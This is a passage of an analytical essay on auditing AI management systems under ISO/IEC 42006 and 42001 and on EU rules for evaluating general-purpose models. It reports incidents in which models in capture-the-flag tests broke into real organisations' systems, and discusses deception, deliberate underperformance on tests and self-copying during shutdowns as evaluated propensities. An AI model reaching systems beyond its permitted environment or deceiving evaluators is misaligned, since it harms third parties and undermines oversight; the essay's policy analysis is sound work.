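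A team that lacks a skill can bring in a technical expert, such as a researcher who tests language models. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the expert can advise the audit team but can't act as an auditor. An auditor must accompany the expert, and the certifier and the client must agree on the expert's role beforehand. There are no minimum qualifications for experts, because certifiers choose them case by case.

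An expert might tell the auditors that the client's deception test is too easy. The auditors then decide whether that is a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), and they might leave it out of the report if they don't understand why it matters. A certifier must have access to technical expertise, but it doesn't have to bring an expert to an audit if it considers its auditors competent enough.

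Whoever decides whether to issue the certificate must not have carried out the audit. A reviewer at the certifier first reads the audit report, and must meet the same education, work experience and training criteria as an auditor. If a separate employee then makes the decision, a note in the standard exempts that person from the criteria on IT experience, AI experience, training and auditing. They must still understand ISO/IEC 42001 and be able to evaluate audit results.

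This is defensible if the decision-maker's job is to confirm that everyone followed the procedure. But it means no one after the reviewer is likely to catch a technical mistake, and the reviewer may have seen only the auditors' account of the tests.

### Independence

Like notified bodies, certifiers are paid by the companies they assess. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to show that their sources of income don't compromise their impartiality. It identifies commissions for referring new clients as a possible threat, but it doesn't set a fee scale or stop a company from seeking out a lenient certifier.

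The rules on consultancy are much more specific than the AI Act's. A certifier can't sell advice on management systems to anyone, even through a company it controls. For a certifier's ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO/IEC 42006 specifically rules out consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. So the certifier can't serve as a client's external data protection officer, for example.

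ISO/IEC 42006 also settles two cases that the AI Act leaves to national authorities. A certifier may teach public courses if it uses only generic, publicly available information, but this permission doesn't cover in-house training for a client. It may also do a readiness check before the audit if the only purpose is to establish the audit's scope and whether the client is ready.

Auditors can point out weaknesses but can't recommend a specific solution. For example, they could write that a company has no procedure for retesting its chatbot after an update, but they couldn't recommend a particular test, because at the next audit they would be judging their own advice.

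A certifier also can't carry out a client's internal audits (the checks a company makes on its own management system), even if it calls them "inspections". If it has done a company's internal audits, the accepted remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that company. The same period applies to staff who advised the client on its management system. The AI Act has no waiting period. Two years won't remove every loyalty, but accreditation bodies can enforce a fixed period.

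ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing altogether, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows it for other management systems. A certifier therefore probably can't have a laboratory test a client's chatbot and rely on the findings in its audit. Notified bodies, by contrast, can subcontract tests if the provider agrees.

The ban doesn't apply to individual contracts with outside auditors and experts, which don't count as outsourcing even if those people work for another organization. A certifier could hire one of the laboratory's researchers for a few days, provided that the researcher discloses any past relationship with the client. The certifier would remain responsible. But much of a testing laboratory's usefulness comes from its computers, its collection of hostile prompts and the colleagues who check one another's grading, and one researcher can't bring all of that.

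Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to their clients' annual revenue. This is stricter than the AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" insurance, although, according to a note, the cover isn't meant as product liability insurance.

### What the auditors look at

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client needs to withhold any confidential or sensitive information (the standard's examples are source code and raw data). The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client arranges suitable access.

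This gives the certifier some bargaining power but no right to see anything in particular. The standard doesn't define "adequately", and the certifier has a financial reason to decide it has seen enough, since it may otherwise lose the client. A company could probably keep its model's parameters secret and still get a certificate, because an auditor doesn't need them to check whether staff follow a testing procedure.

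The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the client's AI policy and risk assessment, and establish whether the client is ready for stage 2. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certification firm, describes a preparatory visit that usually lasts two days and includes a meeting with top management. Before stage 2, the certifier must review the written stage 1 report and confirm that the stage 2 auditors are competent. The leader of the stage 1 team can do this, so someone who doesn't know much about language models may decide whether the stage 2 auditors know enough about them.

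In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They must also determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls its risks require, and whether it has met its own objectives for the system.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three ways to collect evidence: interviewing people, observing them at work, and reading documents and records. The list isn't exhaustive, so an auditor could also question the chatbot, but the clause doesn't require it.

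A company that sells a customer-service chatbot might require staff to test it for deceptive answers with 1,000 prompts before every release. An auditor could interview the tester, watch a test run and ask for the records of three of the last twelve releases. Complete records would show that the company followed its rule for those releases, but not that the prompts were hard enough to reveal deception.

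Sampling can also miss procedural failures. If the company skipped the test for one of the twelve releases, an auditor who picks three at random has a 25% chance of choosing that one. Certifiers must tell clients that their evidence comes from a sample and include a disclaimer saying so in the report.

Before the company can get a certificate, it must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier can't verify it within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

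Certification normally runs in three-year cycles. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit, which doesn't have to cover the whole system, at least once each calendar year. The first must take place no more than 12 months after the certification decision. In the third year, the certifier audits the whole system again. It can also visit unannounced to follow up a complaint or a change but, unlike a notified body for medical devices, it never has to.

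Clients must report changes that could affect whether their management system still meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, new managers and major changes to processes. A new model isn't among them, and a company that developed one under the same procedures might think it has nothing to report. The chatbot company could replace its model twice between annual audits without telling the certifier. That would be consistent with a certificate that covers procedures, but customers may assume somebody has looked at the new model.

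### How long an audit takes

Annex A of the standard contains binding rules on audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a firm that offers help with planning these audits, gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The number of days depends on how many people work on AI and on the company's role. A selection:

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
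|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

These figures come secondhand from Sensiba's commercial page, but its method fits the headings of Annex A in ISO's final draft (2025), which refer to the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and to factors for adjusting the time.

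In an invented example, a chatbot company has 40 people working on AI full-time and 20 support staff who each spend half their time on it. Sensiba counts part-time work as full-time equivalents, so the total is 50. The company develops the chatbot, sells it and uses it for its own customers, so it has several roles and the estimate is 13 auditor days. Sensiba also allows companies to base the estimate on their most demanding role, which would give 10 days if this company counts as an AI producer. The certifier then has to consider factors such as the company's complexity and the risks of its products.

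Thirteen days gives each member of a three-person team a little over four days, including time to discuss findings and write the report. A company with 150 people working on AI gets 17.5 days, which is only about 35% more audit time for three times as many people.

This is enough time to interview staff and read a sample of records, but not to test the chatbot properly as well. If a grader needs two minutes per answer, grading 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours, or just over four working days. The team would also need a second grader to check consistency, which brings the total to more than eight working days, not counting the time to write the prompts. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues expect even their lowest level of assurance for an AI company to take weeks to a few months.

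The two standards conflict on whether a technical expert's time counts toward the audit's duration. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, while ISO/IEC 42006 applies the times in Annex A to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". Specific criteria override ISO/IEC 17021-1 where they exist, so the ISO/IEC 42006 rule probably applies. Under that rule, a certifier could give three of the 13 days to a language-model expert, who would replace an auditor for those days. If the ISO/IEC 17021-1 rule applied, the expert would be an extra expense, and a certifier that competes on price would be tempted to do without one.

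### A team that meets every criterion

The following three people are invented. They arrive in 2027 to audit the chatbot company.

| Member | Education | Work | Audits in the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Law degree | Six years in data protection, and then one year reviewing AI products that an insurer wanted to buy | All stages of three information-security audits, under a qualified supervisor |
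| Second auditor | Computer science degree | Five years in a retailer's IT department, and then two years managing a chatbot from an outside supplier | Ten days of quality audits, under supervision |
| Third auditor | Statistics degree | Four years as a data analyst, and then two years using machine learning to forecast sales | Three information-security audits, under supervision |

All three auditors, including the leader, have experience of a first certification and a surveillance audit. They have also done the 24 hours of training, hold a recognized qualification and keep their knowledge current. They have studied ISO/IEC 42001 and the customer-service business. Between them they know the relevant laws, software development, risk assessment, data quality, bias and the basics of language models. The certifier has written down why it considers that sufficient.

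An accreditation body would struggle to reject this team, but none of its members has ever tested a language model. They could lack the skills to:

- write prompts that tempt a chatbot to deceive, and change them when the first attempts fail
- distinguish a deceptive answer from an honest mistake, and get two graders to apply the distinction in the same way
- get the best performance out of a model, so that they don't mistake clumsy instructions for a lack of ability
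- look for signs that a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it
- use a model's parameters and inner workings to investigate why it gave an answer
- follow what a model does over a long task in which it uses other software

The third auditor could calculate a confidence interval for 20 deceptive answers out of 1,000, but might not know whether the prompts were good at revealing deception.

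A strict accreditation body could argue that testing language models is one of the "technical aspects of the activity to be audited", so someone on the audit team needs skill in it. The certifier could answer that it is auditing how the company manages its tests. The wording supports either reading, and the certifier decides how deep the team's knowledge must be.

A more general reply is that the standard was never meant for testing models. According to ISO, it exists so that certifiers can competently assess organizations that develop, deploy or offer AI. Every certificate must state that it doesn't authorize the company to label its products, processes or services. An auditor who checks a hospital's hygiene procedures doesn't need to know how to perform surgery. Requiring every certifier to employ language-model testers would be wasteful, since many clients only use AI for tasks like sorting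 invoices.

That is a good answer for most of the audit, but it is less convincing for the requirement to determine whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. If the chatbot company's objective is to keep deceptive answers below 1%, the auditors have to decide whether it has succeeded. They can rely on the company's tests, but somebody must be able to tell whether those tests would reveal deception, and the invented team may not be able to. Requiring a technical expert whenever a client's objectives concern a model's behavior would help without turning the audit into a product test.

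The standard's introduction allows a certification scheme for AI products to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests". Relying on the certificate makes sense for checks of the company's procedures, but it would be a mistake for tests of the product, because the certifier may not have done any.

### How accreditation bodies apply the standard

The United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, started a pilot program before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Six certifiers had applied by July 2024, according to *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), from the British Measurement and Testing Association (BMTA). At that time, UKAS was still working out what its own assessors needed to know to judge certifiers' competence in AI.

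BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (January 2026). The Dutch body RvA has also accredited BSI for this work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. UKAS has also accredited LRQA.

In its announcement, UKAS said BSI was accredited to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and didn't mention ISO/IEC 42006. UKAS may well have checked the newer criteria, since it knew about the standard during the pilot. But the announcement alone doesn't show that BSI's auditors meet the four-year minimum or the other conditions in clause 7.2.2. Customers who care about this should ask the certifier which standard its accreditation covers.

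The Indian board, NABCB, explicitly includes the new clauses in its form. The certifier names the document that addresses each requirement, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. This works well for the 24 hours of training, because assessors can check the records for them. It works less well for the "skills to apply" knowledge of AI, because a certifier can have an excellent written procedure for evaluating skills and still evaluate them badly.

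Accreditation bodies may spend little time checking a certifier they already know against a new standard. When ISO revised ISO/IEC 27006-1, the equivalent standard for security certifiers, UKAS estimated that it would initially need 1.25 days per certifier to review the changes and do related office work. It planned to visit a certifier's office only if the documents left doubts (UKAS, *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*). An AI standard introduces more unfamiliar material, so a review that short would be a weak check on whether auditors understand it.

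Accreditation bodies are making some effort to interpret the standard consistently. UKAS hosts a training course on it, with contributions from the Dutch, Australian and Israeli accreditation bodies, according to AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*. The text may also become a European standard. CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), is open for public comment until 10 October 2026. Adoption alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

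The security standard also shows that a new edition can drop a fixed minimum. Its previous edition required auditors to have four years of work experience in IT, the same minimum that ISO/IEC 42006 sets for experience in IT or data protection. The 2024 edition requires only "sufficient" experience. When asked whether six months or a year would now be acceptable, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, replied that there is no set limit (*ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006*, 2025). The certifier decides, and must demonstrate that its auditors meet the standard's other competence requirements.

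ISO/IEC 42006 currently sets a minimum amount of work experience for AI auditors, and six months would clearly fall short of it. The minimum can exclude talented people, but without it certifiers would have to judge skill themselves, and they save money by hiring less experienced people. Security certifiers have had many years to develop that judgment, whereas BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls AI management systems "a new certification market".

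## An AI developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and what it covers

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman Compliance, an American firm, issued the certificate, and Anthropic said the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited Schellman. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 six months after the announcement, so Schellman made its decision before the minimum requirements for auditors' experience were final.

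Schellman's website is inconsistent about the accreditation. A banner on the *ISO Certificate Directory* calls the firm the first ISO 42001 certifier that ANAB accredited. The *ISO Business Policy* lists five standards for which Schellman has ANAB accreditation, and ISO 42001 isn't one of them. Most likely, nobody has updated the policy page, but a customer who relies on the certificate could check with ANAB.

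In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the certificate on a help page about its commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also includes it in its registry, in *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). Neither listing proves that the certificate is valid today. Schellman's directory is the better place to check, because the firm marks suspended certificates there. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate should come up for renewal around January 2028.

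The announcement doesn't specify which products, models or offices the certificate covers. A reader needs the certificate itself to find out, and Anthropic offers it through its Trust Center. The help page suggests that the certificate covers the commercial products, but doesn't make clear whether it covers research models that Anthropic never sells.

Other large developers describe their scope more precisely. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models. Schellman did that audit too. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a wider scope that covers the company's consumer and business products and models, in its roles as AI producer and provider, but doesn't name the certifier. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists the company's AI platform, its Agentforce product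 and the AI in Slack. A certificate can therefore cover one family of models or nearly everything a company sells.

### What the standard requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same basic structure as their standards for quality and information security, so a company already certified to either can reuse much of its paperwork, as Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained* points out.

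The customer-service chatbot company from the earlier examples would start with a **risk assessment**, in which it lists what could go wrong with its AI, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and decides which risks it must reduce. It also needs an **impact assessment**, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For example, if the chatbot might talk customers out of legitimate refunds, the impact assessment has to record that some customers could lose a lot of money, even if the effect on the company's profits would be small or positive.

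The company then sets objectives for its AI work, which should be measurable where practical. One might be to keep deceptive answers below 2%. Managers must review progress, and the company must audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

Annex A of the standard contains 38 **controls**, which are measures for managing risk. The controls cover areas such as the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users, and relationships with suppliers and customers, according to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a small company that sells voice agents. A company doesn't have to apply all 38. It compares the measures it needs with Annex A, adds its own where necessary, and records the result in a **statement of applicability**, with a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. If the chatbot company buys its language model from another developer and never trains it, it could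 reasonably exclude a control on training data.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, this statement defines the scope of certification. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on. So a company can't openly leave its riskiest product out of the risk assessment and still get a certificate for the whole business.

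Customers often see only the certificate, though. The voice-agent company lets anyone download its certificate but provides its statement of applicability only on request, as part of a larger package. Someone who sees only the words "version 3 of the statement of applicability" on a certificate can't tell which controls the company left out.

### From one control to the auditor's evidence

Control A.6.2.4 is the one closest to how a model behaves. It covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it is fit for its intended use). A company must define and document its measures for both, and specify criteria for using them. The standard's guidance suggests that the company consider its test methods, how well the test data represent real use, and what results it requires before a release. The guidance also mentions acceptable error rates, but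 doesn't set any.

Suppose the chatbot company writes four rules to implement this control. An auditor could check them as follows:

| The company's rule | Evidence the auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| Run 1,000 deception prompts before each release | The prompts and the dated test log for a release that the auditor picks |
| Have two people grade every answer | Both sets of grades, and a record of how the graders settled disagreements |
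| Don't release the chatbot if more than 2% of answers are deceptive | The final result and the signed release approval |
| Let only a director approve exceptions | The list of exceptions, with the director's reasons |

If the log for the March release is missing, the company has broken its own rule and the auditor can record a nonconformity. The same applies if the result was 2.6% and the company released the chatbot without a director's approval. The auditor should also check when the company last changed the limit. If it raised the limit from 2% to 3% two days after getting a result of 2.6%, the test may be worthless even if the records are complete.

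But the company chose the prompts, the grading method and the 2% limit. Suppose a competitor uses harder prompts and stops a release at 0.1%. At a million answers a day, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 deceptive answers, and 0.1% would mean 1,000. Both companies can get the same certificate, and neither certificate has to include a percentage.

The auditors have some influence over these choices because they must judge whether the company's controls fit its risks. If the company rated deception as a severe risk, they can ask how it justified a limit that allows 20,000 deceptive answers a day. The company might reply that most of these would be harmless exaggerations about delivery times. The auditors could find that unconvincing, but they can't point to a lower number in the standard or recommend a better test.

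The standard leaves the limits to companies because it applies to spam filters and to software that looks for tumors, and no single error rate would make sense for both. A standard for one type of product could set limits, but this one covers the management of AI in general. So a certificate is a claim about process, and can confirm at most that a company sets limits and follows them.

### Why the chatbot can't carry the mark

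Under NABCB's checklist, a certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that might suggest the product conforms. The mark is also banned from laboratory test reports. By the same logic, a developer shouldn't put it on a report of its model's test results, because readers might think the certifier had checked them.

The company may still state on packaging or in accompanying information that it has a certified management system. The statement must identify the company, the standard and the certifier, and must not imply that the product itself is certified. A certifier that finds misleading claims must act, and could demand a correction, suspend the certificate or go to court.

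This rule is easier to follow on a cardboard box than in an announcement about language models. Gauthier and Leist correctly describe IBM's certificate as one for the management system of Granite. But they also write that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models", and quote an IBM vice president who calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". A hurried reader could easily conclude that somebody had tested the models and found them good, when the certificate means that IBM's procedures met the standard.

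Anthropic's announcement has a similar problem. It describes the certificate as independent validation of the company's framework for managing risk, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of that framework. The auditors could check that Anthropic has such tests and runs them, but the certificate doesn't independently confirm that the models behave as intended.

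Snowflake, which sells a data platform, says another advantage of the certificate is that companies can use it to demonstrate responsible practices "without exposing proprietary model details". This is convenient for a developer with trade secrets, but a buyer should also conclude from it that the certificate can reveal little about the model.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations, and it described the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player attacks a practice system to find hidden information. Developers use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it.

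The practice systems were supposed to be fictional and isolated. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to passages that the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes from the disclosure. But the models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that helped run the tests. When the models' search for the target led them to real systems, they treated these systems as part of the exercise and got in using basic techniques. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the outside firm as Irregular and the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic didn't plan to release.

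The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations the same day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and notified the affected organizations on 27 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, four of which affected the same organization.

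The incidents don't show that Schellman should have refused the certificate. Schellman issued it more than a year before the first incident, and a company can have adequate procedures in January 2025 and still make a serious mistake in April 2026. Certification is not a guarantee against failures, and the standard requires companies to have a process for correcting them. Anthropic's quick response in July could count as evidence that parts of its management system worked. The procedures for working with outside testers may already have been weak when the auditors looked at them, but the public facts don't show that.

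An ordinary audit would have been unlikely to discover the incidents by sampling. A random sample of 100 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the six. For an even chance, the auditor would have had to read more than 15,000 runs. The auditor could have checked much more quickly by asking for proof that the test environment was cut off from the internet, or by watching an engineer try to open a public website from inside it. As with the invoices in the PIP case, this would have depended more on knowing what to ask than on advanced technical skill.

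The certificate also couldn't have been used to predict how any of the models would act. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that each of the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that its targets were real, even though all three came from the same company, with a single certificate for its management system.

The incidents don't show that the models were trying to defy Anthropic either. Anthropic had told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, and they acted accordingly. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how much weight a model should give its instructions when the evidence contradicts them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across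 the industry, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

### What the next audit should ask

Schellman could have made a special visit after the disclosure, but the rules let it wait for the next annual surveillance audit.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had to report the incidents to Schellman. The rules' examples of what clients must report include changes in organization and management, but not incidents. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt in training, stronger security rules and organizational changes. Anthropic probably had to tell Schellman at least about changes of that kind.

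ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to have the skill to trace a serious incident back to the management system, but it doesn't expressly require the team to investigate any particular incident. The wording also refers to incidents with serious effects on "affected persons", while the victims here were organizations. Still, it would be odd for a team that needs this skill to ignore a client's most serious publicly known failure. Another clause requires certifiers to adapt their surveillance to problems with the client's AI systems, which also supports an investigation.

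A useful surveillance audit would cover at least these points:

- **Scope.** Does the statement of applicability cover safety tests of unreleased models? Even if an outside firm's test environment is not fully within the scope, the auditors must ensure that the client's risk assessment covers the connection to it.
- **Responsibility.** Who had to confirm that the environment was isolated, Anthropic or the outside firm? The auditors should read the contract and the setup instructions, and ask the engineers on both sides what they believed at the time.
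- **Risk assessment.** Before April 2026, had Anthropic listed the risk that a model in a hacking test could reach real systems? If so, the auditors should find out which control was supposed to prevent it. If not, they should ask how the company decides which risks to list.
- **Monitoring.** Why did about three months pass before anyone noticed the earliest incident, and would Anthropic have looked without OpenAI's disclosure?
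- **Correction.** Do the new safeguards work? Auditors who only read the revised procedure won't know, so they should watch somebody try to reach the internet from a test environment.

The auditors would then have to decide whether they have found a nonconformity. If they have, the rules forbid them to suggest its cause. They can record, for instance, that nobody had verified that the test environment was isolated, but Anthropic has to explain why. This preserves the auditors' independence, but it means the company that made the mistake gives the first account of what went wrong. The auditors must then judge whether that account is good enough.

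A certifier must suspend the certificate of a client whose management system has "persistently or seriously" failed to meet the requirements. Three months of unread warnings might meet that threshold, though a single misunderstanding with a contractor might not. Outsiders will learn little about the reasons for Schellman's decision, whatever it is, because audit reports are confidential and Schellman says it doesn't publish complaints about clients unless a court requires it. If the directory still lists the certificate as valid, Schellman may have investigated and been satisfied, or may not have looked yet.

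Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified companies would not reliably show whether certification makes AI developers safer. Companies that seek a certificate may already have been more careful, and the counts depend on how thoroughly each company looks. Anthropic found six bad runs because it reviewed 141,006, whereas a company that reviewed none would have reported zero. A better study would have outsiders apply the same checks to comparable developers before and after certification.

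### What the certificate is worth under the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard. ISO and IEC wrote it for use anywhere in the world.

For the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI, the European standards organizations have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286. They put it out for public comment in late 2025. The two documents overlap, since both deal with responsibilities, testing, data and corrections, but they have different purposes:

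| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act |
| Main purpose | Managing AI according to the organization's own objectives and risks | Making sure that each system meets the Act's requirements |
| Who decides what is necessary | Mostly the organization | Mostly the Act |
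| Presumption of conformity | No | Only once the Official Journal lists it, and only for the requirements it covers |

Suppose the chatbot company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could assess the risk of poor human supervision as small and explain why it needs no further control. The Act, however, requires human oversight for every high-risk system. It also requires a plan for monitoring the tool after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, whether or not the company's own risk assessment calls for them.

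The company could reuse its test procedures, training records and lists of who is responsible for what, and then add what the Act requires. But the European standard would only partly solve the problem of companies choosing their own pass marks. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so even a provider with an excellent quality management system must decide how many qualified applicants its tool may wrongly reject.

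Even a finished European standard might make little difference for Anthropic's models, because Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model is not by itself such a system. A company that builds a hiring tool on Claude would need its own quality management system and couldn't use Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its place.

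## Outside evaluators of general-purpose models under EU rules

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude. Developers of the most capable models must test them for dangerous behavior, which is the closest EU law comes to addressing alignment. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and notified bodies have no role. Outside testers need neither a designation nor an accreditation.

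### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that are about as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have longer to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

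Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The explicit requirement is instead in a voluntary Code of Practice. Virkkunen's reading may still be defensible, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the AI Office could argue that this now includes testing by outsiders.

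Independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that follows the Code has a good defense, but the AI Office can still find its tests inadequate.

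### Loss of control and propensities

Every signatory must assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists deception, power-seeking and misalignment with human intent or values among the possible causes.

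The Code also distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it is inclined to do). The listed propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, disregard for the law, and "colluding" with other AI models. Developers must consider these propensities when they look for sources of risk, and their evaluations must cover propensities where relevant. Neither Article 31 nor ISO/IEC 42006 mentions anything similar.

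The Code's broad definition of deception covers behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, so an evaluator doesn't have to prove that the model knew those beliefs were false. A chatbot that always gives customers the wrong refund deadline could count as deceptive even if it is simply mistaken. This makes deception easier to measure, but a high rate might reflect ignorance rather than an inclination to mislead. The definition also specifically includes a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

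Propensities matter less when the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For the four listed risks, the developer must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. If a developer defined a tier as "the model can copy itself to another computer without help", two models with that ability would be in the same tier, even if one tried to copy itself in 1 of 10,000 simulated shutdowns and the other in 1 of 10. The developer would still have to take the difference into account in its overall estimate of the risk, but the Code doesn't limit how often a model may misbehave.

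It makes sense to start with capabilities, because a model that can't copy itself won't do so whatever its inclinations, and a test of ability is usually easier to interpret than a test of character. Once a model has the ability, the remaining question is whether it will use it, and the Code lets developers decide how much weight to give that question.

The Code is more helpful on whose intentions count. Each developer must send the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. An evaluator who sees this document can compare the model's behavior with it. However, the developer writes the specification and could leave it vague on the points where the model does badly.

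### When a developer must bring in an outsider

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again when something important changes. Outside evaluators must take part alongside the developer's own team. This requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer may need one group that understands pathogens and another that understands loss of control.

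There are two exceptions. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is **"similarly safe or safer"** than an older reference model with regard to the same risk. It must meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
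- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

The exception makes sense for small updates. If a developer releases a cheaper and weaker version of a chatbot, a second month of tests for biological weapons would waste the time of scarce experts. The exception is less convincing for loss of control, because the required benchmarks measure capabilities, and a difference in propensities only counts if the developer knows about it. Further training could make a model more inclined to deceive without changing its scores, and the developer might not discover this without the kind of evaluation that the exception lets it skip.

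The reference model may not have had an outside evaluation either. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A newer model can become a reference once it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. The Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from using each update as the reference for the next, so several "minor" increases in risk could add up before any outside evaluation.

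The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it can go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires.

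When assessors are scarce, a face recognition provider that needs a notified body therefore can't sell its system until it finds one, but a frontier model developer that can't find an evaluator for loss of control can still release its model. A developer that uses an exception must justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report, a confidential safety report on each model.

### What makes an evaluator "adequately qualified"

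An outside evaluator needs "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". It must also have security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information it needs to see.

The second phrase is the important difference from Article 31, which requires knowledge of AI but doesn't mention skill in testing. The two engineers who took a short course before applying to assess a chatbot for stadium guards would have trouble meeting this testing requirement. The invented ISO/IEC 42001 audit team, whose members had never tested a language model, would fail it.

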